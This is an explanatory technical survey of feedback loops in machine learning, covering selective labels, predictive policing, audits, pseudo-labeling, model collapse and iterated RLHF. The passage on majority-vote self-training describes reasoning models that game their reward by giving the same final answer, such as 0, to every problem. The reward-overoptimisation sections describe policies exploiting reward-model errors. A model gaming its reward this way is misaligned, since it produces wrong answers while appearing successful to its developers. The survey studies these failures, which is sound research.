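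Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that a single refit can make a model much worse even when the population never changes. In their example, every applicant would repay. One applicant in ten has the feature value x = 1 and the others have x = −1. The model computes a score θx, with θ between 0 and a maximum B, and the lender accepts anyone with a score of at least zero. The best θ for the whole population is 0. But with any positive θ, the lender accepts only applicants with x = 1, and because all of them repay, the next fit raises θ to B, which gives the largest error possible in the allowed range. A lender who starts at exactly 0 accepts everyone and stays at 0. The example depends on a misspecified model, since no value of θ can predict repayment confidently for both groups.

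### The policing urn

Predictive policing systems use records of past incidents to decide where to send officers, who then add to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as an urn whose red and black balls stand for recorded incidents in regions A and B. Each day the model draws a ball, sends the only officer to the matching region, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the model adds another ball of the same colour. An unvisited region adds nothing to the records, just as an unflagged item adds nothing to the known harm in assumed-harmless training.

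If both regions have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits to A follows a beta distribution, Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of balls. Starting with one ball of each colour makes every long-run share between 0 and 100% equally likely. Starting with 609 and 379 balls, the share ends up near 62%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The expected share always equals the starting share, so the loop gain is 1 on average, and the system never learns that the crime rates are equal.

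If the rates differ at all, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of 10% and 11%, the region with more crime eventually gets every visit. This result describes the limit, which can be very far off. Ignoring chance, the number of A balls grows in proportion to the number of B balls raised to the power 10/11. From an equal start, B's records would have to grow about 2,000-fold before B received two thirds of the visits.

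The drift is faster if old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two regions of Oakland, starting with their historical incident counts of 609 and 379 and removing each record with a probability of 1% per round. Estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier region, but that region's share converged to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

Reports from residents reduce the error because they reach the police regardless of where officers patrol. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier region a long-run share of 59.9%, which is much closer to the correct 56.7% but still too high.

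Their repair discounts the discoveries that the patrols themselves make more likely. If officers go to A 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. Let p be the share of visits to A, and λ_A and λ_B the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The expected number of new records per day is then

- p × λ_A × (1 − p) for A,
- (1 − p) × λ_B × p for B.

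The factor p(1 − p) is common to both, so new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. In their simulations, the repaired urn converged to the correct shares. They also tested the repair on an existing implementation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. After the repair, its predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

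With a 90–10 split and equal crime rates, the repair discards 82% of discovered incidents. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search harder in one region, the repaired system learns the wrong ratio. If a region gets no visits, there are no records from it to rebalance.

### Random audits and inverse-probability weights

A random audit checks a sample of the items that the model did not select, drawn at random with known probabilities. In the two-kinds example, suppose auditors read 5,000 of the 99,000 unflagged messages. They can expect to find about 21 harmful ones, 3 of kind A and 18 of kind B. Each audited message represents 19.8 unflagged ones, so the auditors would estimate about 420 missed messages, with a standard error near 90. The 95% interval runs from about 245 to 595, which puts recall between 49% and 70%. This range is wide, but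 it rules out the 100% estimated from the reviewed messages, and the audit also shows that most of the missed messages are of kind B.

Engineers can use the same weights to retrain the model. Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each item's loss by Rᵢ/πᵢ, where πᵢ is the probability that someone checks item i, and Rᵢ is 1 if someone does and 0 otherwise. Flagged messages have a weight of 1 and audited ones a weight of 19.8. The 18 audited B messages therefore count as about 356, and adding the 40 flagged ones brings B back to about 40% of the harm.

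The method works because the weights cancel the selection on average. If yᵢ is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, the weighted count Σ Rᵢyᵢ/πᵢ has the expected value Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = Σ yᵢ, the true number of harmful items. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Ensign and colleagues describe their repair as a version of it that drops records instead of reweighting them.

In records that nobody designed as an audit, analysts usually have to estimate πᵢ, and a wrong estimate biases the result. Alonzo recommends doubly robust estimators, which combine the weights with a prediction ρᵢ of each item's label:

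estimated number of harmful items = Σ [ρᵢ + Rᵢ(yᵢ − ρᵢ)/πᵢ].

The first term uses the predicted label of every item, and the second corrects those predictions using the checked items. In large samples the estimate is right if either the probabilities of being checked or the predictions are right. A random audit guarantees that the probabilities are right, so poor predictions can make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

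Like other importance weights, inverse-probability weights fail for items that had no chance of selection. If πᵢ = 0, then Rᵢ is always 0 and the item never enters the sum. Suppose the auditors skip the messages with the lowest scores, and 180 of the missed B messages are among them. The estimate then centres on 240 missed messages instead of 420, and a larger audit narrows the error bars without correcting this bias. Very small probabilities also cause problems, because one harmful message with a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection adds 1,000 to the estimate if selected.

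### Sampling by score band

The auditors can find more harm with the same effort if they sample at different rates in different score bands. Suppose 9,000 unflagged messages score just below the threshold and include 300 of the 420 missed ones. The other 90,000 include 120. With 5,000 checks, the results would be:

| Audit plan | Harmful messages found, on average | Estimate of missed messages, on average | Standard error |
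|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 21 | 420 | 89 |
| 1,650 near the threshold, 3,350 elsewhere | 59 | 420 | 66 |
| All 5,000 near the threshold | 167 | 300 | 15 |

The mixed plan gives an estimate as precise as about 8,600 checks at a uniform rate would, and supplies nearly three times as many harmful examples for retraining. The last plan finds the most harm and has by far the smallest standard error, but its estimate is 120 too low. It also uses the model's own scores to decide what to leave unchecked, so it can miss harm that falls in a blind spot and gets a very low score.

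Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how much it matters how checks are spread across test scores. They simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients and estimated the AUC, which measures how well a test ranks ill people above healthy ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The true value was 0.75. When doctors verified 10% of the patients, spread fairly evenly over all test scores, 95% of the corrected estimates lay between 0.677 and 0.820. When doctors verified 60% but almost nobody with a low score, the range was 0.552 to 0.819. It was wider despite the extra checks because they found so few of the ill patients the test had missed.

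### The cost of auditing rare harms

In the two-kinds example, the reviewers read fewer than two flagged messages for each harmful one they find, while the auditors read about 240 unflagged messages for each. The relative standard error is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of harmful messages found, so 21 finds give an error of about 22%. If missed harm were ten times rarer, the auditors would have to read half of the unflagged messages to get the same error.

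When an audit finds very few missed cases, a single case can change the conclusion. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which gave 122 of 435 women the reference examination and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study found no false negatives, and they calculate that a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. An audit that finds no missed cases is still informative, but less than it seems. If none of 5,000 randomly checked unflagged messages is harmful, up to about 60 of all 99,000 unflagged messages could still be harmful, at 95% confidence.

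Reviewers' mistakes matter more as harm becomes rarer. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.4% of harmless messages as harmful, the audit of 5,000 messages produces 20 false positives alongside the 21 true ones, and the estimate of missed harm nearly doubles. Reading the 41 marked messages a second time takes little effort and removes most of this error.

Detecting a blind spot takes much less work than measuring it. A random audit of 500 messages has an 88% chance of finding at least one missed message. For a team that has never looked at unflagged items, a small audit in every round therefore seems well worth the effort, even if the resulting estimate of recall is too noisy to publish.

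Some audits are unethical or impossible. De Groot and colleagues note that doctors now consider it unethical to give low-risk patients an invasive angiogram just to rule out a blood clot in the lungs. For many cancers, doctors can't verify a negative scan by biopsy, because the scan doesn't show where to take the sample.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method for when the missing labels can't be obtained. The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability that each rejected case has a positive label, then fits the model to minimize an approximation of the worst-case loss within those limits. The distance between this refit and one with all the labels is at most proportional to the average gap between the limits, counting accepted cases as zero. In their lending simulations, the method came close to retraining with all the labels. The bound depends on the limits containing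 the true probabilities. An analyst who knows nothing about the rejected cases has to set the limits at 0 and 1, which makes the bound very loose when the lender rejects most applicants.

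## Training on labels the model gave itself

Reject inference in lending is one example of training on pseudo-labels, which the model supplies itself and the next fit treats as true. Engineers in other fields use them when unlabelled data are plentiful and true labels are expensive. A typical loop has four steps:

1. Train a model on a small set of items with true labels.
2. Use it to predict labels for a large set of unlabelled items.
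3. Keep only the predictions in which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold (confidence filtering).
4. Retrain on the kept items and return to step 2.

In the earlier loops, the labels came from outside the model, for example from moderators who read flagged messages or from crowd workers whose labels are then filtered by co-teaching. Such labels can be wrong or one-sided, but they can also contradict the model, whereas a pseudo-label always agrees with the model that produced it.

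The new information in this loop comes from the unlabelled inputs. If photographs of cats and dogs form two separate clusters in a model's features, a few labelled photographs show which cluster is which, and thousands of unlabelled ones show where the gap between the clusters lies. The loop can therefore improve a model if the gaps in the data separate the classes.

### Confirmation bias

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the term confirmation bias for a network's overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. A confidence filter removes predictions the model is unsure of but keeps confident mistakes. The next model trains on those mistakes as if they were correct. This tends to raise its confidence in them, so they pass the filter more easily in the next round.

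Scattered labelling mistakes do little damage because correct labels on similar items outnumber them. Mistakes that share a cause are more harmful. If a model labels nearly every fox as a dog, the retained foxes are all labelled as dogs, so there are no correct fox labels to counteract the mistake.

*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels once training has converged, and reports that the bias worsens as true labels become fewer. Better pseudo-labels early in training improved the final model, which suggests that much of the overfitting happens at that stage. Arazo and colleagues found two effective remedies. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. The other remedy sets a minimum number of truly labelled images in every training batch, so that each update uses some labels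 the model didn't produce.

### A boundary that corrects itself or drifts

Whether the loop corrects an error can depend on the sizes of the classes. Suppose measurements come from two normally distributed classes, each with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 and +2. The model is a single boundary that labels each point by the side it falls on. In each round, the analyst moves the boundary to the midpoint between the means of the two labelled groups. With true labels that midpoint would be 0, so θ* is 0.

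In a round with the boundary at t, the share of a class with mean μ that lies above t is 1 − Φ(t − μ). The average of x over the class, counting points below t as zero, is μ(1 − Φ(t − μ)) + φ(t − μ). To get the upper group's mean, we weight both quantities by class size, sum each over the classes, and divide the second sum by the first. The lower group's mean then follows from the overall mean.

With equal classes and a boundary that starts at 0.5, the group means are 2.13 and −1.89, so the boundary moves to 0.12. If 90% or 99% of the points belong to the lower class, a boundary that starts in the right place moves away from it:

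| Round | Equal classes | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.12 | −0.14 | −0.59 |
| 2 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −1.03 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.26 | −1.32 |
| In the end | 0 | −0.33 | −1.91 |

With equal classes, the loop gain near 0 is about 0.22. Few points lie near the boundary, so moving it changes few labels. When the boundary is exactly at 0, equal numbers of points from each class fall on the wrong side, and their effects on the midpoint cancel.

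When one class is nine times as large as the other, a boundary at 0 still puts 2.3% of each class on the wrong side. But that 2.3% of the large class makes up 17% of the upper group and lowers the group's mean from 2 to 1.76. Points from the small class make up only 0.3% of the lower group, whose mean is −2.05. The midpoint therefore falls to −0.14, which lets more of the large class into the upper group and lowers the upper group's mean again. In the terms used earlier, selection adds a bias b of −0.14 to a perfect fit. The gain rises from 0.47 to about 0.67 but stays below 1, so the boundary settles at −0.33. Accuracy drops from 97.7% to 95.6%. The most accurate boundary for these class sizes is at +0.55, on the other side of 0.

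This loop is k-means clustering with two clusters, which reduces the total squared distance between each point and the mean of its group. When the classes are the same size, the most compact grouping happens to match them. When the ratio is 99 to 1, splitting the large class down the middle gives more compact groups than separating the two classes. The upper group then contains 47% of all points, and only 2% of those belong to the smaller, upper class.

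Confidence filtering moves the result of the 9-to-1 loop from −0.33 to about −0.01 if the analyst computes the means only from points more than 1 away from the boundary, because few points from either class lie that far on the wrong side. Filtering would not help if the small class had a rare variety centred at −4, because those points would pass the filter with the wrong label in every round. True labels also help. If a random half of the points keep theirs throughout, the unfiltered loop settles at −0.11.

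### Mixing human labels with the model's labels

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) is an early analysis of a growing data set that mixes human labels with a model's own. Its example is a website where some people tag their photographs by hand and others accept a model's tags. Developers collect the photographs again from time to time and retrain the model on everything. Each round adds m items with human labels and k items with labels from the latest model, and nothing leaves the data set. The kinds of photograph do not change, and there is no confidence filter.

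They track a bias statistic, such as the share of images that the model labels as dogs, and compare its value under the model's labels with its value under human labels. Their result requires consistent calibration, which means that the model's labels differ from its training data in this statistic by at most δ on average. The condition must hold for any labelling of the same inputs, because the labels in the training data change as the loop runs. The error δ must also not increase as the data set grows. The bias amplification then never exceeds

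((m + k)/m) × δ.

To derive the bound, let D be the excess bias already in the training data. The model's labels then have an excess of at most D + δ, and the human labels have none, so the new batch has an excess of at most k(D + δ)/(m + k). The worst case stops growing when this equals D, at D = kδ/m. Adding the model's own δ gives the bound. This is the formula b/(1 − g) again, with δ as the bias and the model-labelled share k/(m + k) as the gain. If the model labels half of the new data, the limit is 2δ, and if it labels 80%, the limit is 5δ.

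A more accurate model can have a larger δ. Suppose two thirds of the women in a set of images are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the images distinguishes them. Labelling them all as nurses is right 67% of the time but raises the share of nurses in the new labels to 100%, whereas labelling a random two thirds as nurses is right only 56% of the time but leaves the share unchanged. Taori and Hashimoto therefore expect loops to be more stable when a model's outputs resemble random samples from its training data. Classifiers that fit their training data perfectly often behave this way, even though they always output the most likely label.

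They tested this on CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which they rebalanced so that half the images were dogs. The first model trained on 50,000 images, and each of 90 rounds added 5,000 more, for a total of 500,000. The share of images that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively because the training set was larger, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift toward dogs.

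Part of this stability comes from the growing data set. Training each model on a random sample of only 50,000 images from the accumulated data made the bias grow more and come closer to the bound.

A second experiment began with a much larger δ. From a data set of everyday activities, it used those in which 60% to 80% of the people were labelled female. About 70% of the people in these images were women, but the first model predicted 90%. After 16 rounds, the models predicted 97% when they supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. The bound placed no limit on this increase, since adding five times the 20-point error to the true 70% gives 170%. In activities with a male majority, the models came to predict a larger share of men.

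The way a model generates text also mattered. Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to complete sentences, with 80% of the new completions coming from the model. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. With nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the likelier words, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable completion, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the bound allowed. They attribute this to beam search's lack of a calibration guarantee. Deliberately overfitting the model brought the final figure for beam search down to 0.8, but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

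### A reward model that labels its own data

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, apply pseudo-labels to reward models. They train a first reward model on 15% of the available preference labels. This seed model then estimates the probability that each answer in the unlabelled pairs is good. The filter has two modes:

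- **Clear cases:** keep a pair if one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45.
- **Fine distinctions:** when too few clear cases remain, keep a pair if the two scores differ by more than 0.3.

They retrain the reward model on the kept pairs together with those from earlier rounds, and stop when neither mode finds enough pairs (600 on one data set). This took about three rounds of self-labelling. The table gives the accuracy of the reward models, which is how often they score the preferred answer higher, averaged over three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

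| Data set | Source of the preference labels | Seed model (15% of labels) | After self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Summarize | People | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| Stack Overflow | Readers' votes | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

The average gain is 7.9 percentage points, and in five of the twelve combinations of model and data set, the self-labelled reward model beat the one trained on all labels. The first round added 4.5 points on average. The second added the least, and it lowered accuracy for the largest of the three models on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns little from more of the same easy pairs. The third round switched to fine distinctions, and accuracy rose again.

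The loop used outside information beyond the 15%. Before training any reward model, the researchers fine-tuned the language model on the preferred answers from a separate 30% of each data set. Some of the gain may come from what the model learned about people's preferences in this step. The questions and answer pairs also came from existing data sets, and the researchers chose the thresholds after comparing how well the resulting reward models performed, which presumably required true labels.

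Their convergence proof is weaker than their experiments. It assumes that the seed model and its confident labels are each right more than half the time, and concludes that retraining never lowers accuracy. The 9-to-1 boundary is a counterexample. The starting model is 97.7% accurate and 99.8% of the labels the filter keeps are correct, but the next fit is slightly less accurate because nearly all of the few remaining errors push the boundary the same way. Huang and colleagues write that a rigorous analysis is still needed.

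They also used the final reward models to train policies. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, their Llama 3 8B policy won 30% of comparisons against a policy trained with the full-label reward model and lost 36%. They never fed the new policy's answers back to the reward model because of the computation required. The results therefore cover only a few rounds on fixed text and do not show what would happen if the policy and the reward model kept changing each other.

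### Models that reward their own answers

Longer loops have produced less stable results. In majority-vote training, a language model answers the same question many times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and reinforcement learning rewards every attempt that matches it.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on labels it chose by answering each problem 32 times and taking a vote. On two of their three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on new problems matched the peak from training with true answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose at a similar rate for the first 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, although the reward kept rising. The model had learned to give almost the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees a unanimous vote.

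*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows how complete this failure can be. A 3-billion-parameter model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams and, in another problem, derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel. It still gave 0 as its final answer to both, and received the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the mechanism for a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If each round trained the policy to its optimum, the new probability would be

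p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β) per round. Suppose β = 1, and the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and other answers otherwise. After three rounds, it gives that wrong answer 93% of the time and the right one 4%. Actual training moves only part of the way each step, but He and colleagues prove that it converges on the initial majority answer as long as that answer stays in the majority and its probability keeps rising.

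Their experiments mostly fit this account. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using its confidence as the reward. In 22 cases the model only became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. On larger training sets, all five self-generated rewards they tested raised accuracy at first and lowered it later, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Changing the settings affected when the collapse came but almost never prevented it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) likewise reports that more random sampling changes the speed of the collapse but not whether it happens.

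However, reinforcing a wrong answer to one question can help with others. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems that it mostly got wrong, it began to solve two problems outside the training set that it had previously failed. They suggest that the training makes the model more likely to give its most common answer to any question, which helps wherever that answer is correct. This could explain why accuracy rises before it falls.

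*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about models that judge their own responses. It proves that, under its assumptions, the influence of the initial model decays exponentially with the number of rounds and the remaining error shrinks as the sample grows. This may not hold for majority voting, where it would mean that an unlucky start doesn't matter. The proof relies on a quantity that reflects the model's internal consistency and stability, and the collapsed models above were perfectly consistent. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the conditions under which training without labels works are still unsettled. The long majority-vote runs so far support He and colleagues, but they used models far smaller than the leading ones.

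Other loops stall without collapsing. *RemoteZero* (2026) reports six rounds of training without labels for a model that interprets satellite and aerial images. The model's test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, when the gains had nearly stopped. The gains continued when the researchers kept adding new images, so the fixed supply of images was probably the main limit.

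Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, studied systems in which one copy of a model invents questions and another answers them. They report that such systems often plateau quickly or get worse, as the questions become less varied and errors reinforce themselves. Using an 8-billion-parameter model, they compared R-Zero, which relies on majority-vote labels alone, with their own method, which adds questions and answers from a human-curated set of 232,000:

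| Training | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human data | 53.7 |
| Their method, 1% of the human data | 55.1 |
| Their method, 5% of the human data | 56.7 |
| Another model, all of the human data | 56.0 |

Their method also selects questions of medium difficulty, so the human data may not account for the whole improvement over R-Zero. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) also starts from some labelled data, and its pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds.

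Shafayat and colleagues found that engineers can also use a small amount of outside information to decide when to stop training. True answers to 1% of the problems were enough to identify a point close to peak accuracy. They also tried taking every pseudo-label from the original model and never updating them, which requires no true answers. Training stayed stable and reached comparable accuracy. The labels were no more accurate than before, but the new fit no longer influenced them, so the fourth premise of the argument against refitting was false. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse.

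*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that many of the more elaborate safeguards reduce confirmation bias but still tie the reward to the model's own answers. It considers rewards from outside the model more promising, such as those based on running a program against tests or checking a proof with software, because these checks do not become less reliable as the model changes.

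### Model collapse

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models that train on the output of earlier models. These models generate whole items, such as texts or images, rather than only labels for real ones. Errors can accumulate even if the data is unfiltered and the fitting method is unbiased.

Suppose a model estimates the mean of a normal population with a known standard deviation of 1 from 100 real measurements, so its standard error is 0.1. It then generates 100 artificial measurements around its estimate, and the next model trains only on those. The new estimate contains all of the old error plus a new sampling error of the same typical size. The loop gain is 1, so as the process repeats, the errors form a random walk, and the standard error of the 100th model is 1.0. If each model also estimates the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations from its sample mean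 by 100, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per round, and rare values gradually disappear.

The standard error stays bounded if every model trains on the 100 real measurements together with all the artificial ones generated so far. The new batch in round t then makes up only 1/t of the data and adds 1/t² as much variance as the first sample did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the standard error never exceeds 0.13. Shafayat and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues on accumulating real and synthetic data as one of several ways to prevent model collapse. They consider it an open question how far such findings apply to reinforcement learning on labels the model gave itself, where the model does not train directly to imitate its own text.

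Keeping the original data gives less protection against systematic errors in pseudo-labels. Random errors partly cancel, but a consistent bias of δ accumulates. In Taori and Hashimoto's setting, if people stop supplying labels (m = 0) while the old data remain, the bound on the bias grows slowly but without limit, roughly in proportion to δ times the logarithm of the data set's size. The bound has a fixed limit only if people keep labelling a constant share of the new data.

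## Reward models retrained on outputs they helped to select

A model trained partly on its own labels needs a steady supply of human labels to keep its errors bounded. Iterated RLHF provides them, because people judge every new comparison. But the previous reward model influenced the answers being compared, so an error in its scores can affect which answers people see next, though not how they judge those answers.

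*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers rarely run production RLHF just once, and instead keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Human judgements seem hard to replace in these updates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports only limited gains from refitting part of a reward model to its own pseudo-labels.

### One round of iterated RLHF

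A round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers, y₀ and y₁, to each of many prompts x.
2. People say which answer in each pair is better.
3. Developers fit the reward model R to these comparisons, often together with earlier ones.
4. They train the policy to get high scores from R, and the trained policy writes the answers for the next round.

The usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

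P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1/(1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. Developers fit R to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so any fault that both answers share cancels out. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which both answers come from the current policy. If that policy ends every answer with the same flattering sentence, the comparisons can't show whether people like the sentence, though comparisons with an earlier policy's answers could.

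In step 4, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The new policy π then maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. If training reached its optimum, the probability of each answer would be proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(R(x, y)/β).

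### Why the highest-scoring outputs are overrated

Training on scores favours good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose each output's score is its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2, and its correlation with quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The 10% of outputs with the highest scores, a rough stand-in for the outputs of a trained policy, have an average score of 2.48. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the score, so each contributes 1.24 to this average. The selected outputs are therefore better than average, but by only half as much as their scores indicate.

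Within this top 10%, the correlation between score and quality is only about 0.38. Statisticians call this range restriction. Dropping the low scores cuts the variance of the score to a share v = 0.17 of what it was, which lowers a correlation r to

r√v / √(1 − r² + r²v).

The higher-scoring output is the better one in 75% of random pairs, but in only about 62% of pairs from the top 10% by score, where the scores are closer together. SAT scores predict graduation weakly within colleges partly for the same reason.

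The reward model has not changed, and an output with a given score still has an expected quality of half that score. A developer who tested the model only on the new policy's answers might wrongly conclude that it had deteriorated.

In this example, stricter selection continues to help. The top 1% of outputs by score have an average quality of 1.88. Overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, requires errors that grow as the policy moves towards high scores. Errors often grow this way because the policy begins to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

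### Which errors the next labels correct

Iterated RLHF selects training data based on its inputs. The chance that a pair of answers gets a label depends on their text, which the reward model sees, and people's verdict on a given text doesn't depend on why the policy wrote it. How much this selection harms the reward model therefore depends on whether the comparisons cover all the relevant kinds of answer and whether the model can represent people's preferences.

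Suppose the starting policy writes plain answers 90% of the time, padded ones 5% and concise ones 5%. People like plain and padded answers equally and concise ones a little more, so the true rewards are 0, 0 and 0.5. Among 100 comparisons, only about nine are between a padded and a plain answer, and about nine are between a concise and a plain one. By chance, the first reward model gives padded answers a score of 1 and concise ones −0.5.

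With β = 0.25, the optimal policy for these scores writes padded answers 75% of the time and concise ones 0.2% of the time, compared with 28% concise answers under the true rewards.

In the next 100 comparisons, about 37 are between a padded and a plain answer. The padded answers win about half of these instead of the predicted 73%, so the next fit mostly corrects their score. But on average fewer than one of the 200 answers is concise, so the reward model continues to score concise answers too low.

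The result depends on where the developers start the policy. If they go back to the original policy, 0.7% of the new answers are concise, or one or two in each batch of 200, so the score for concise answers can slowly recover. If they continue from the current policy and penalise only further movement away from it, padded answers stay at 75%, because the corrected reward model scores them the same as plain ones and so training does not reduce their share. Concise answers then fall to about one in 4,000. A random audit, in which people also label some of the original policy's answers in every round, would prevent this loss of coverage.

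### When the reward model cannot represent the preferences

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain overoptimisation as covariate shift with a misspecified reward model. They argue that reward models are generally misspecified, so the model that best fits the starting policy's answers is usually not the one that best fits a later policy's answers. Training may therefore miss the best policy however much data the developers have.

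Retraining on new answers helps, but it can overshoot. Suppose quality depends only on length and equals −(x − 2)² for an answer of x hundred words, so 200 words is best. The reward model can represent only a straight line, R = wx. The starting policy writes answers of about 100 words, and the penalty for departing from that length is 0.8(x − 1)².

When people compare answers of around m hundred words, their choices reveal only the local slope, w = 2(2 − m). The policy then moves to the length that maximises score minus penalty, which is 1 + w/1.6. If it could train on true quality with the same penalty, it would write 156 words. The lengths in successive rounds are:

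| Training data for the reward model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest comparisons only | 100 | 225 | 69 | 264 | 20 |
| All comparisons so far | 100 | 225 | 147 | 153 | 155 |

A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons learns that longer is always better if those answers are short, and that shorter is always better if they are long. The loop gain is −1.25, so the error changes sign and grows in every round. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds makes the model's slope, w, the average of all the slopes so far, which damps the swings even though the reward model is still a straight line.

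### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) experimentally compared several versions of the loop in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They credit a 2022 Anthropic paper with first using iterated RLHF, to improve reward models that had too little data on high-scoring answers.

Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A much larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons in place of people, so they could measure the true reward throughout. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm data set, trained a reward model and optimised the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

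In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed to below zero once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies that started afresh each time kept positive gold scores at that distance. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed each round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. In every round, the two distributions of scores also moved apart again as the policy got far from its start, and the average scores did not fully reflect this.

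Pooling all past comparisons worked best. Wolf and colleagues also tried drawing equal samples from every round while keeping the total constant, but this was only slightly better than using the newest comparisons alone. Pooling therefore probably helped mostly because it provided about four times as much data by the last round. Overshooting was probably not the main problem, because equal samples would then have worked as well as pooling, as they would in the length example.

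Combining past reward models avoids training on a growing data set. For reward models with 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their weights worked no better than using the latest model alone. For those with 160 million, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as training on the pooled data.

Returning the policy to its starting point in every round was the most robust choice. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, with equal samples of past data, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same sampling method and a reset, it improved in every round. Starting partway between the old and new policies improved results on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

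Wolf and colleagues say the continued policies failed partly because prolonged training makes outputs less varied. They also point out that resets limit how far the policy can improve over many rounds.

These results might be less optimistic with human labellers in place of the gold labeller. People can be inconsistent, and a fluent but wrong answer may fool both them and the reward model, in which case new labels would not correct the error. The models are also tiny by current standards.

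### Alignment collapse

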